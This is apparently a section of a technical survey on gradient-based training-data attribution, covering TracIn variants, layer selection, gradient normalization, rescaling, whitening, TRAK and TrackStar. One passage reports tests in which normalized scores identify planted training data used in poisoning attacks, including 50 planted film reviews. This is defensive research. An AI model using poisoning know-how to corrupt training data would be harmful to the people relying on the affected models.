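A language model's first layer is a table with one list of numbers, the embedding, for each word in its vocabulary. TracIn-WE, the method that Yeh and colleagues propose, applies TracIn to this table alone. A word's embedding has a nonzero gradient only if the word occurs in the example, so at each checkpoint the dot product reduces to a sum over shared words:

$$\text{TracIn-WE}(z, z') = \sum_{v \,\in\, z \cap z'} \nabla_{E_v} \ell(w, z) \cdot \nabla_{E_v} \ell(w, z')$$

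where $E_v$ is the embedding of word $v$. This makes the method cheap even though the table is large (23 million parameters in BERT-base), because two sentences typically share fewer than five words. A faster version keeps only the ten word positions with the largest gradients in each sentence.

The score depends on context as well as on shared words, because the gradients reach the embeddings through all the later layers. Yeh and colleagues compared sentence pairs that all contained the word "not". The dot product for "not" was 0.34 between two examples in which it negated "like", and −0.05 when one of the two used it in "not only". Sentences with no ordinary words in common can still get a score, because BERT adds the same start and end markers to every input.

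The deletion test on BERT models covered three tasks: detecting toxic comments, sorting news, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The toxic-comment test removed 10 to 100 training examples for each of 40 queries, with ten retraining runs at each setting. Removing TracIn-WE's proponents lowered the output for the correct class by 0.100 on average, compared with 0.013 for last-layer TracIn's. On the news task, the drops were 0.166 and 0.021. On these two tasks, removing ten of TracIn-WE's proponents changed the prediction more than removing a hundred of last-layer TracIn's. The advantage was smaller in RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, where removing TracIn-WE's proponents lowered the output by only 0.030.

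Shared words explain part of this success. On the toxic comments, a baseline that replaced the gradient comparison with a standard measure of word overlap produced a fall of 0.067, much larger than that of any last-layer method. On the inference task, where a single "not" can reverse the answer, word overlap produced almost no fall (0.004), while the ten-position version of TracIn-WE produced a fall of 0.198.

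The transformer experiments compared only the embeddings and the last layer, so they couldn't show that the first layer is the best one. Yeh and colleagues also limit their claim about the last layer to classifiers in which the whole model was trained.

### A test that includes the middle layers

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, compared influence scores computed from the embeddings, four equal groups of attention layers, and the classification head (the last layer). They tested RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. For each task, they flipped 20% of the training labels, fine-tuned the model, and scored every training example by its average influence on a validation set. Then they removed the lowest-scoring 30%, retrained, and measured test accuracy, repeating everything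 with ten random seeds.

The cancellation ratio was a poor guide to accuracy after retraining, with a rank correlation never stronger than 0.4 in either direction. The expected pattern was reversed in Llama. From the first quarter of the attention layers to the head, the ratio fell from 8.4 to 3.1, but TracIn's win rate (the share of comparisons with other layers that a layer won) also fell, from 0.54 to 0.17. Vitel and Chhabra also proved that, for some queries, including a high-cancellation parameter can separate a mislabelled example from a clean one more clearly. They acknowledge that it can do the opposite for other queries, so the theorem shows that cancellation is not a universal test, but not how often it fails.

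The best layers differed between models. With TracIn, the embeddings performed best most often in RoBERTa, as Yeh and colleagues would predict, but the first quarter of the attention layers did so in Mistral and the second quarter in Qwen. The head ranked last or tied for last in all four models. With DataInf, an approximation of the influence function, RoBERTa's best layers were the last quarter before the head.

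The best layers depend on the task too. Vitel and Chhabra also fine-tuned Qwen and Mistral on grammar and mathematics instructions and checked whether the scores favoured training examples of the same type as the query. Early layers did poorly on this test, and the best results generally came from around layers 20 to 24, out of 28 in Qwen and 32 in Mistral.

This doesn't directly refute TracIn-WE. Vitel and Chhabra froze the word embeddings and trained only the head and small matrices added to the attention layers, so no training example could affect the model by changing its embeddings. They also looked for examples that harm performance on a whole validation set, whereas Yeh and colleagues looked for examples that affect the model's prediction on one query.

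### Averaging and voting

Vitel and Chhabra's results also show how unequal scales distort a sum over layers. In Llama, filtering with TracIn scores from all the layers gave accuracy within 0.7 percentage points of filtering with the head alone on every task. Both averaged 68.9% over the eight tasks, while removing examples at random averaged 76.3%. Most likely, the head and the other late layers, which give similar scores, outweigh the early ones in the sum.

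They tried two other ways to combine scores. One adds up each training example's rank across queries and layers, so that no single large score can dominate. The other is a vote, in which every query, at every layer, gives $k$ votes to the lowest-scoring training example, $k-1$ to the next, and so on down to zero. Both leave out queries that the model got wrong. Voting greatly improved TracIn on Mistral, as the average accuracy over the eight tasks shows:

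| Layers used for TracIn (Mistral 7B) | Averaging | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| Attention layers 1–8 | 75.2% | 78.6% |
| Attention layers 9–16 | 73.3% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers 17–24 | 70.8% | 77.7% |
| Attention layers 25–32 | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Classification head | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| All | 70.2% | 78.3% |

Accuracy was 73.6% after random removal and 81.9% after removing all the mislabelled examples plus some clean ones. The choice of layer changed accuracy by five points with averaging but by only one with voting. Much of the apparent difference in the layers' information therefore came from how well averaging extracted it.

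Unequal scales are at most part of the reason, because summing ranks also removes them but raised the head's accuracy only to 70.6%. A more likely reason is that the tasks have two classes. A training example tends to score positively for queries with the same label and negatively for queries with the other label. Mislabelled examples have large errors and therefore large gradients, so they rank near the top for some queries and near the bottom for others. These extremes offset each other in averages and summed ranks, but votes count only the bottom positions.

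If so, voting works partly by finding training examples with large gradients. That would also explain why voting made results worse on Mistral when Vitel and Chhabra used cosine similarity, which ignores gradient length. As with TracIn's self-influence test, finding mislabeled examples this way is only weak evidence of good attribution.

### A learned weight for each group of parameters

Li and colleagues, whose formula for the best weights appeared in the previous section, weight every group of parameters instead of choosing a layer. They first measured how much the groups differ. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 5,000 paintings and divided the trainable parameters into 128 consecutive groups. They then computed attribution scores from each group's gradients with D-TRAK, a gradient method designed for this kind of image generator, and calculated a separate linear datamodeling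 score for each group.

Some groups were nearly useless. The best were in two blocks in the second half of the network, which expands a compressed image back to full size, but even there the average was only 5.6%. All the groups together reached 22.7%, so using any single group would have lost most of the signal.

The most useful groups also depend on what the user wants to know. In another experiment, Li and colleagues generated pictures that combined a known subject, style and background, and counted how many of the top ten training images matched each element. Tuning the weights to subjects raised the share that matched the subject from 19% to 51%, but lowered the share that matched the style from 62% to 31%. They measured these shares on subjects and styles not used to learn the weights.

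For TracIn, the weighted score with $M$ groups is

$$S_w(z, z') = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j \; g_j(z) \cdot g_j(z')$$

where $g_j$ is now the part of the gradient that belongs to group $j$, and no weight is negative. Nobody knows the true influences, so Li and colleagues learn the weights from the method's own results. For each query in a special set, they compute the weighted scores of all $N$ training examples, take the $k$ highest, and adjust the weights to minimize

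$$L(w) = -\,\frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} S_w(z_i, z')}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_w(z_i, z')^2}}$$

They pick the top $k$ again after every adjustment. The dot products for each group stay fixed, so learning the weights usually takes less than a minute.

Minimizing the loss maximizes the signal-to-noise ratio if the top $k$ examples really are influential. Their average score is then roughly proportional to $\sum_j w_j \alpha_j$, where $\alpha_j$ is the sensitivity of group $j$, as in the previous section. Most of the other examples have almost no influence, so the denominator mainly measures noise and is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 \sigma_j^2}$, where $\sigma_j^2$ is the group's noise variance.

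The weights improved every method that Li and colleagues tried. These are some of the linear datamodeling scores:

| Model and data | Attribution method | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | TracIn | 9.7% | 17.6% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | TRAK | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| Stable Diffusion, paintings | TracIn | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| Stable Diffusion, paintings | D-TRAK | 22.7% | 25.2% |
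| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | TracIn | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | TRAK | 12.7% | 14.6% |

TracIn here uses only the final checkpoint. TRAK compresses the gradients and multiplies them by the inverse of their second-moment matrix, so it already corrects for some of the imbalance. It gained less from the learned weights than TracIn did. On text, the weights closed less than half of the gap between TracIn and unweighted TRAK. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, they raised TracIn's tail-patch score from 0.04% to 0.65%, but LoGRA, a relative of TRAK, reached 1.78% without them.

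### Can the weights reinforce an error?

The weights are learned from the same rankings they are supposed to correct. If a ranking puts the wrong examples on top, training increases the weights of the groups that put them there. The derivation does not account for this because it assumes that noise averages out among the top $k$, even though an example can reach the top $k$ because its noise is high.

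For instance, suppose there are 10,000 training examples and two groups whose scores contain no information about influence. In the first group, the scores follow a normal distribution. The second is the same except that ten examples with huge gradients score 50 standard deviations above zero for every query. With $k = 10$, the top-ten average is about 3.4 times the root-mean-square score in the first group and about 27 times in the second. Minimizing the loss therefore strongly favors the second group, even though it would return the same ten irrelevant examples for every query.

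Li and colleagues observed a similar failure on a set of 600 generated images, where TracIn's score fell from 9.3% with equal weights to 6.2% with weights learned from the top 100 examples. They attribute such losses to examples among the top $k$ that have no real influence. A small $k$ reduces the risk unless those examples rank at the very top.

Dividing by the overall size of the scores stops the weights from favouring groups just because their scores are large. When Li and colleagues removed this division, TracIn's score on the paintings dropped to 6.9%, below the 17.6% it achieved with equal weights.

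The evaluation is the best evidence that the weights don't mainly amplify errors. The linear datamodeling score depends on retrained models, so a method can't score higher just by agreeing with its own earlier rankings. Li and colleagues also used separate examples to train the model, learn the weights and evaluate them. However, they searched over ten values of $k$ for each task, and if they chose the value with the best evaluation score, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

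They also learned the weights without using the method's own rankings. They cropped, flipped or recoloured a training image, used the result as a query, and treated the original as the correct answer. On the paintings, these weights raised TracIn to 22.3%, slightly more than the self-taught weights did. TracIn's gain there evidently doesn't depend on learning from its own rankings, although finding the original of an altered image is much easier than attribution in general.

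Two other checks are less reassuring. Adding random noise to the scores during learning did little harm, even when the noise was several times larger than the scores' normal variation. But this doesn't rule out harm from a systematic preference for the wrong examples, which wouldn't average out over many examples as independent noise does. Weights learned with one attribution method often helped another, but the methods all start from gradients of the same model and may share its biases. For DAS, the most accurate method on the paintings, weights learned with three of the four other methods made the results worse.

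Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weights inherit some of the original method's bias. The weights also can't correct an imbalance among parameters in the same group, because they all share one weight. A separate weight for each parameter could correct this, but Li and colleagues warn that it might overfit.

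## Training examples with large gradients

Reweighting the parameters can't help when one training example has large gradients in all of them. Such an example can be a top proponent for queries that have nothing to do with it, a problem that also arises in reinforcement learning. In their survey, Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that all queries of one class can end up with nearly the same list of top proponents. At a single checkpoint, the TracIn score is

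$$g(z) \cdot g(z') = \lVert g(z) \rVert \, \lVert g(z') \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the query's gradient multiplies every training example's score equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The length of the training example's gradient does, and it is the same for every query.

The usual correction is unit normalization, which divides each example's whole gradient by its length and so leaves only the cosine. Suppose a model has two parameters, and two unrelated queries have gradients $(1, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 1)$. Training example A resembles query 1, B resembles query 2, and C is an outlier:

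| Training example | Gradient | Dot product, query 1 | Dot product, query 2 | Cosine, query 1 | Cosine, query 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| C | (10, 10) | 12 | 12 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The dot product puts C first for both queries, while cosine similarity puts A first for query 1 and B first for query 2.

If all the gradients for the first parameter become ten times larger, as they could after a change of units, Query 2's gradient becomes $(2, 1)$. Its cosine similarity is then 0.93 with C, 0.89 with A and only 0.45 with B, which was the best match before. Unit normalization does not correct this imbalance between parameters.

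### Why some examples have large gradients

A training example can have a large gradient because its loss is high. By the chain rule, an example's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the model's output, multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with the parameters. In a two-class classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the size of the first factor is one minus the probability the model gives the example's label. This is 0.01 if the label gets 99% and 0.99 if it gets 1%, so the badly predicted example has a gradient 99 times as long if the second factor is the same.

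Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call this the low-loss penalty in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, because it ranks well-predicted examples lower. They proved that a lower loss always means a smaller first factor for a model with a single output and a common loss such as cross-entropy or squared error, but there are exceptions for models with several outputs.

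Wrong labels are an extreme case, because a model that has learned the right pattern gives a wrong label a low probability. *TAKE* (Vo, Nguyen and Gupta, 2026) states this as a theorem about self-influence at the end of training. If correctly labeled examples have gradients no longer than $\epsilon$ and mislabeled ones have gradients of at least $\delta$, the average squared gradient length is higher for the mislabeled examples by at least $\delta^2 - \epsilon^2$. This follows almost directly from the assumed bounds, which fail if the network has memorized the wrong labels, because their gradients then shrink too.

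In language models, length matters as well. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, average the loss over the tokens of each completion (the answer that the model learns to produce). They found that shorter completions have longer gradients. As a simple explanation, they suggest treating each token's gradient as a vector $\mu$ shared by the whole text plus independent noise. If the noise has an average squared length of $\sigma^2$, the expected squared length of the gradient for $n$ tokens is

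$$\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \;\;\text{(average)} \qquad\qquad n^2 \lVert \mu \rVert^2 + n\sigma^2 \;\;\text{(sum)}$$

With $\lVert \mu \rVert = 1$ and $\sigma = 10$, averaging makes a ten-token text's gradient about three times as long as a thousand-token text's. Summing makes the thousand-token text's gradient about 32 times as long as the ten-token text's. Xia and colleagues caution that the noise isn't independent, because the tokens of a text are related.

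Cosine similarity is the same whether token gradients are summed or averaged, since the sum and the average point in the same direction, but it still depends on length. If $\mu$ pointed exactly along the query's gradient, the cosine would be about 0.30 for ten tokens and 0.95 for a thousand, because noise makes up most of the short text's gradient. Unit normalization could therefore replace a bias toward short texts with a bias toward long ones.

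In practice, it helped. Xia and colleagues selected the best 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for each of three target tasks, and compared models trained on the selections. (Their score uses each training example's Adam update in place of its gradient.) The table shows test performance, with the average length of the selected examples in brackets:

| Target task | Random selection | Dot product | Cosine |
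|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TyDiQA (finding answers in a passage) | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH (step-by-step reasoning) | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

On two of the tasks, selecting examples by dot product did slightly worse than selecting them at random. Xia and colleagues don't regard this as a failure of the influence formula. A short example may well lower the query's loss the most in a single step, but a model trained only on short examples doesn't learn to write long answers.

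### Relative influence

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) addresses the problem for influence functions. It selects the training example that would change the query's loss the most if it were reweighted, subject to a limit on how much the whole model may change.

Raising the weight of example $z$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ moves the parameters by a distance of $\varepsilon \lVert H^{-1} g(z) \rVert$. It changes the query's loss by $\varepsilon$ times the influence $I(z, z') = g(z')^{\top} H^{-1} g(z)$, ignoring the sign. If the parameters may move no further than $\delta$, then $\varepsilon$ can be at most $\delta / \lVert H^{-1} g(z) \rVert$, so the best example is the one with the highest absolute value of

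$$\frac{I(z, z')}{\lVert H^{-1} g(z) \rVert}$$

Barshan and colleagues also derive a version that limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead of the movement of its parameters:

$$\frac{I(z, z')}{\sqrt{I(z, z)}}$$

Here the denominator is the square root of the example's self-influence. Without the Hessian, both formulas reduce to the dot product divided by the length of the training gradient. This gives the same ranking of examples as cosine similarity.

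For 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, influence functions selected only 2,704 different training images as top proponents. The model gave these images' labels an average probability of just 0.17. The first version of RelatIF selected 8,582 different images, with an average probability of 0.93. Another test used a network that classified surnames by language. For the Russian name "Vasyukov", influence functions' top proponents were Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Bakai" and "Jugai", while RelatIF's were names like "Gasyukov" and "Haryukov".

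### Normalizing at every checkpoint

Hammoudeh and Lowd apply unit normalization to TracInCP. They call the result gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

$$\text{GAS}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \frac{g_{t_i}(z) \cdot g_{t_i}(z')}{\lVert g_{t_i}(z) \rVert \, \lVert g_{t_i}(z') \rVert}$$

The length of the query's gradient doesn't affect the ranking of training examples at a single checkpoint, but it does affect how much each checkpoint contributes to a sum over checkpoints. The gradient tends to be longest early in training, when the parameters are still close to their random starting values, and at checkpoints where the model's prediction for the query differs from its final one, so these checkpoints can dominate the TracInCP score.

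For example, suppose both gradients have length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 at an early checkpoint, and length 0.1 and a cosine of 0.9 at a late one. With equal learning rates, the early checkpoint adds 10 to the TracInCP score and the late one adds 0.009. In GAS, they add 0.1 and 0.9. Dividing the TracInCP sum by a single number would keep the ratio between the two contributions the same, so GAS has to normalize the gradients at each checkpoint before adding.

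This gives more weight to the period when the model already predicts the query's final label confidently. It also means that GAS no longer estimates how much the query's loss fell. At the same learning rate, a late step whose tiny gradients barely move the parameters counts as much as an early step that changed the model a lot.

Hammoudeh and Lowd first tested the idea on 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, to which they added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros misclassified handwritten digits about half the time, whereas networks trained with them always classified zeros as airplanes. The 150 zeros were clearly responsible for that prediction, but none of the four standard methods tested, including TracInCP, consistently ranked them among the top five proponents.

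The zeros were so alike that the network easily learned them as a group, leaving each with a loss several orders of magnitude below a typical photograph's. With unit normalization, all the methods consistently ranked zeros in the top five.

They then tried four published attacks in which someone plants training data to change particular predictions. In the text attack, for instance, 50 planted examples among more than 67,000 snippets from film reviews made the model misjudge one chosen review. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every planted example ranks above every clean one and close to zero for a random ranking when planted examples are rare. These are averages over the different versions of each attack:

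| Attack | TracInCP | GAS | GAS, each layer normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at the start of speech recordings | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Altered pixels in photographs | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Planted film reviews | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtly altered photographs with correct labels | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Hammoudeh and Lowd added the layer-by-layer version because the first and last layers of their image network held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length. Normalizing each layer separately removes this imbalance between layers but leaves the imbalance between parameters within a layer. The change improved results against one of the two image attacks and worsened them against the other.

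GAS is especially well suited to planted data, because networks often learn such data quickly and then predict it with very low loss. But GAS also did well on ordinary photographs. Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the top-ranked training images for a query, retrained the network, and checked how often it misclassified the query. On average, removing the images chosen by normalized scores increased misclassification at least as much as removing those chosen by the original scores, whatever share of the data they removed.

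### What normalization discards

Under SGD, an example with a gradient twice as long moves the parameters twice as far, so gradient length is part of its real effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd accept this but object that the standard scores often reflect little besides gradient length. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it gives the same score to two examples whose gradients point in the same direction, even if one of them hardly changes the model. It also makes self-influence useless for finding wrong labels, because the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1.

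Barshan and colleagues' own retraining experiment gives the objection some support. For each of 100 test digits, they removed the top proponent and retrained the model with the same random seed. The query's loss rose by an average of 0.0106 when influence functions chose the proponent and 0.0084 when the first version of RelatIF did. The standard errors were 0.0023 and 0.0027, so this difference could be due to chance. The overall change in the training losses differed far more, at 0.879 for influence functions and 0.080 for RelatIF. RelatIF is therefore the better choice for finding evidence specific to one prediction, but not necessarily for finding the example with the largest effect.

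Some training examples with large gradients have almost no effect on the trained model. In *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, Liu and Yang (2024) tried to find the training texts from which language models had learned private information. Existing methods kept returning texts that contained tokens with very large gradients. When they retrained without such examples, the parameters sometimes changed little or not at all. In a simple digit classifier, they also found that the error in the predicted parameter change grew in proportion to the gradient's length. A high score that comes from a large gradient is therefore less reliable as well as less specific.

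RelatIF didn't work well enough on this task because it divides by a single number for the whole text. Liu and Yang instead replace each token's gradient $v$ with $W(\lVert v \rVert)\,v$, where $W$ decreases as the gradient gets longer, and then apply the same adjustment to the text's total gradient. On texts that the models had repeated word for word, this improved tracing accuracy over the best earlier influence function by 21% to 74%, depending on the model.

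Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, tested the dot product and cosine similarity against retraining. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on four small datasets together, then measured each dataset's real effect by retraining without it. In one experiment, the test task was to name the letter that remained after others were removed from a string. The dataset with the same task and answer format had the largest real effect, but the dot product ranked it third, while cosine similarity ranked it first. Across the four datasets, the correlation with the real effects was 0.49 for the dot product and 0.97 for cosine similarity. In a second experiment, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.83. Four datasets are very few for a correlation, but cosine similarity did better in both experiments.

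### No gain in image generators

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, the paper that introduced DAS, found no such advantage in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The table gives linear datamodeling scores for held-out images, with gradients averaged over 100 noise levels. CIFAR-2 is a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, and the ArtBench sets contain artworks in two and five styles:

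| Training data | Dot product | Cosine | TracInCP | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5.07% | 4.89% | 5.47% | 5.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.40% | 1.24% | 1.26% | 1.25% |
| ArtBench-2 | 16.00% | 16.04% | 17.83% | 18.04% |
| ArtBench-5 | 10.02% | 9.85% | 10.87% | 10.71% |

The differences between normalized and unnormalized scores are all smaller than Lin and colleagues' reported margins of error. On CIFAR-2, TRAK reached 23.6% and DAS reached 43.1%, so there was plenty of room for improvement, and uneven gradient norms were evidently not the main problem. The images within each dataset are all the same size, so differences in example length can't make the norms uneven, and averaging over many noise levels probably evens them out further. For fact retrieval with a language model, by contrast, unit normalization gave the largest gain of all the corrections Chang and colleagues tested.

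## Dividing each parameter's gradient by its typical size

Second-moment rescaling corrects the imbalance between parameters that remains after unit normalization. It divides each parameter's gradient by the square root of that parameter's second moment, $v_j$. A gradient entry of 10 becomes 1 if 10 is typical for that parameter, and so does an entry of 0.1 if 0.1 is typical.

Obtaining the divisors takes almost no extra computation if the training run used Adam or a similar optimizer, which already keeps a running estimate of every $v_j$. Several of the language models in this section were trained with Adafactor, a similar optimizer that saves memory by storing these estimates in compressed form.

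### One gradient or both?

The score multiplies two gradients, and it matters whether we rescale only the training example's gradient or the query's as well. Both options belong to one family:

$$S_\alpha(z, z') = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \frac{g_j(z)\, g_j(z')}{v_j^{\alpha}}$$

The plain dot product has $\alpha = 0$. Dividing one gradient by $\sqrt{v_j}$ gives $\alpha = 1/2$, and dividing both gives $\alpha = 1$.

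Suppose a model has two parameters with second moments of 100 and 0.01, so their gradient scales are 10 and 0.1. Training example A has gradient $(10, 0)$, training example B has gradient $(0, 0.1)$, and the query has gradient $(1, 1)$.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 10 | 0.1 |
| Divide the training gradient only | 1 | 1 |
| Divide both gradients | 0.1 | 10 |

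A's score is 100 times B's under the first rule and one hundredth of B's under the last. Unit normalization wouldn't change the last result, since dividing both gradients by each parameter's typical gradient size gives cosine similarities of 0.01 for A and 1.00 for B.

Dividing once by the typical gradient size estimates the effect of a training step because, momentum aside, Adam also divides each parameter's gradient by $\sqrt{v_j}$. A step on A therefore moves the first parameter exactly as far as a step on B moves the second. The query's loss is equally sensitive to both parameters, so the two examples get the same score.

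Dividing twice instead estimates how the trained model would differ without the example. This calculation is the influence function with a simplified Hessian $H$. When the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability and the model fits its data well, the average of $g g^\top$ over examples approximates $H$, and the diagonal entries of that average are the second moments $v_j$. Keeping only the diagonal reduces multiplication by $H^{-1}$ to division by $v_j$ for each parameter.

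In the example, the first parameter has a curvature of 100, so a gradient of 10 shifts its best value by only $10/100 = 0.1$. The second has a curvature of 0.01, so a gradient of 0.1 shifts its best value by $0.1/0.01 = 10$. Both shifts are also divided by the number of training examples. Removing B therefore matters much more than removing A.

A change of units also affects the two rules differently. If it multiplies a parameter's gradients by $c$, the second moment grows by a factor of $c^2$. Dividing both gradients by the square root of the second moment cancels the change, while dividing only one leaves a factor of $c$. That remaining factor is correct for a single Adam step, because Adam moves the stored number by about the same amount whatever its units, so the underlying parameter moves $c$ times as far.

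Papers don't always distinguish the two rules. Chang and colleagues defend rescaling because it is closer to what the optimizer did and because it is a diagonal approximation of the curvature. The first reason supports dividing once, but the second supports dividing twice, as their method does.

### The first use in fact tracing

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, introduced rescaling to fact tracing, the search for the training examples that taught a language model a particular fact. They fine-tuned mT5, a 580-million-parameter model, on about 1.6 million examples made from encyclopedia sentences with one name blanked out. Their queries were facts the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each query, a method had to rank the sentences stating the fact higher than about 300 others,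 including the 100 best matches from a text search and 100 examples with the same answer.

They reasoned that TracIn should use the updates that training actually made, which were gradients rescaled by Adafactor. This reasoning supports dividing once, but the paper gives no formula for the rescaled score, so it is unclear whether they also divided the query's gradient.

The table shows how much removing one correction from the best version of TracIn changed the results. Both measures run from 0 to 100. Top-ten recall is the share of correct sentences that the method ranks in the top ten.

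| Correction removed | Checkpoints from | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Pretraining | −7.20 ± 2.25 | −2.36 ± 1.63 |
| Rescaling | Fine-tuning | −3.83 ± 4.81 | −11.29 ± 2.05 |
| Unit normalization | Pretraining | −32.90 ± 2.13 | −28.06 ± 1.46 |
| Unit normalization | Fine-tuning | −3.36 ± 4.89 | −10.82 ± 2.24 |

Rescaling helped, although one of its four effects is smaller than its margin of error. It probably had less to correct than usual because Akyürek and colleagues normalized the gradient of each weight matrix separately, which already evens out differences between matrices. Their best scores also came from the word embeddings alone, so large gradients in other layers didn't affect them.

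### Whitening

Rescaling treats each parameter separately, so it doesn't correct imbalances that come from correlation between parameters. Suppose the gradients of two parameters each have a second moment of 1, so rescaling leaves them unchanged, and their correlation is 0.99. The average squared gradient is then 1.99 in the direction where both parameters move together and 0.01 in the direction where they move apart. The first direction adds $1.99^2$ to the variance of the score and the second adds only $0.01^2$, so differences between the two gradients barely affect the score.

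Whitening removes this imbalance too. It uses the correlation matrix $R$, the average of $g g^\top$ over training examples, and replaces each gradient $g$ with $R^{-1/2} g$. After that, every direction has an average squared gradient of 1. The score becomes

$$g(z)^\top R^{-1} g(z')$$

which reduces to dividing both gradients by $\sqrt{v_j}$ when the parameters are uncorrelated.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, $R$ would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Researchers therefore first compress the gradients by random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix $P$ to get a much shorter list of numbers. Dot products between the short lists approximate those between the original gradients.

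TRAK works this way, but its whitening matrix comes from a leave-one-out calculation instead of a wish to tame large gradients. *TRAK* first replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters. For a classifier, the output it approximates is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of this output. Statisticians have long had a formula for the effect of deleting one example from a logistic regression, based on a single step of Newton's method. Applying it to the projected gradients $\phi(z)$ and dropping two terms that didn't help gives

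$$\phi(z')^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi(z)\,(1 - p_z)$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of all the training examples. The factor $1 - p_z$ converts the gradient of the output into the gradient of the loss, apart from its sign.

The inverse matrix accounts for most of the formula's accuracy. On CIFAR-2, the full formula (averaged over models) had a linear datamodeling score of 0.499. Without the matrix, it scored 0.056, the same score TracIn got in a separate comparison. Removing only the factor $1 - p_z$ lowered the score to 0.391.

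### What TRAK gets right and wrong

TRAK's derivation makes three approximations: the linear model, the random projection and the single Newton step. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) derived the size of the error from each for models with fewer parameters than training examples. They compared two extreme cases: a query identical to the training example, which should give a large influence, and a query unrelated to it.

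The single Newton step, which produces the whitening matrix, introduces an error smaller than the influence itself by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The linear approximation is much worse, with an error as large as the influence it is supposed to estimate. But this error grows and shrinks with the true influence, so large influences still come out much larger than small ones.

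Projection can destroy even this separation. Compressing $d$ parameters to $k$ numbers multiplies the score of an identical example by $k/d$, but the score of an unrelated one by about $\sqrt{k/d}$. If $k/d$ is 0.01, the identical example's score falls to a hundredth and the unrelated example's score to about a tenth.

Tong and colleagues checked this on a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters. They divided a low score for identical examples (the 5th percentile) by a high score for unrelated ones (the 95th percentile). A ratio above 1 means the two groups barely overlap.

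| Method | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out effect | 1.66 |
| Linear approximation | 1.49 |
| Linear approximation and Newton step | 1.49 |
| The same, projected to 150 numbers | 1.42 |
| Projected to 100 | 1.11 |
| Projected to 50 | 0.89 |
| Projected to 20 | 0.42 |

TRAK can separate strong influences from weak ones if the projection isn't too small, but it doesn't preserve their exact order. Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern.

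However, the proofs don't show how well whitening handles uneven gradients, because they assume that the average squared gradient is of the same order in every direction. This rules out the extreme imbalance that whitening is meant to correct. The proofs also don't cover networks with more parameters than training examples, for which Tong and colleagues only outline an extension.

### TrackStar step by step

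Chang and colleagues combined rescaling, whitening and unit normalization in a method called TrackStar, which they built to search the entire pretraining corpus of a language model. Each text gets a vector

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2} \, P \, \frac{\nabla \ell(w, z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

where $V$ is the list of second moments and the division applies to each parameter separately. The score of a training example is the cosine similarity between its vector and the query's. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the calculation has five steps:

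1. Compute the loss gradient at the final checkpoint for all parameters except the word embeddings. For a training text, sum over all its tokens. For a query, sum only over the tokens of the answer.
2. Divide each entry by the square root of the second moment that Adafactor estimated during training.
3. Project the result to 65,536 numbers. The model's 32 layers form eight groups of four, and each group has one part for attention and one for the other weights. Each of these 16 parts becomes 4,096 numbers.
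4. Whiten each part separately, with its own 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. This ignores correlations between parts but needs only a sixteenth of the entries of a full matrix.
5. Divide the vector by its length.

Training vectors don't depend on the query, so they can be stored and reused.

Rescaling has to come before projection because each projected number is a random combination of the gradients of all the parameters in its part. Projection spreads an outlier's gradient over all 4,096 projected numbers, so it can no longer be divided separately. TRAK corrects only after projection, when it can adjust these combinations but not the individual parameters' gradients.

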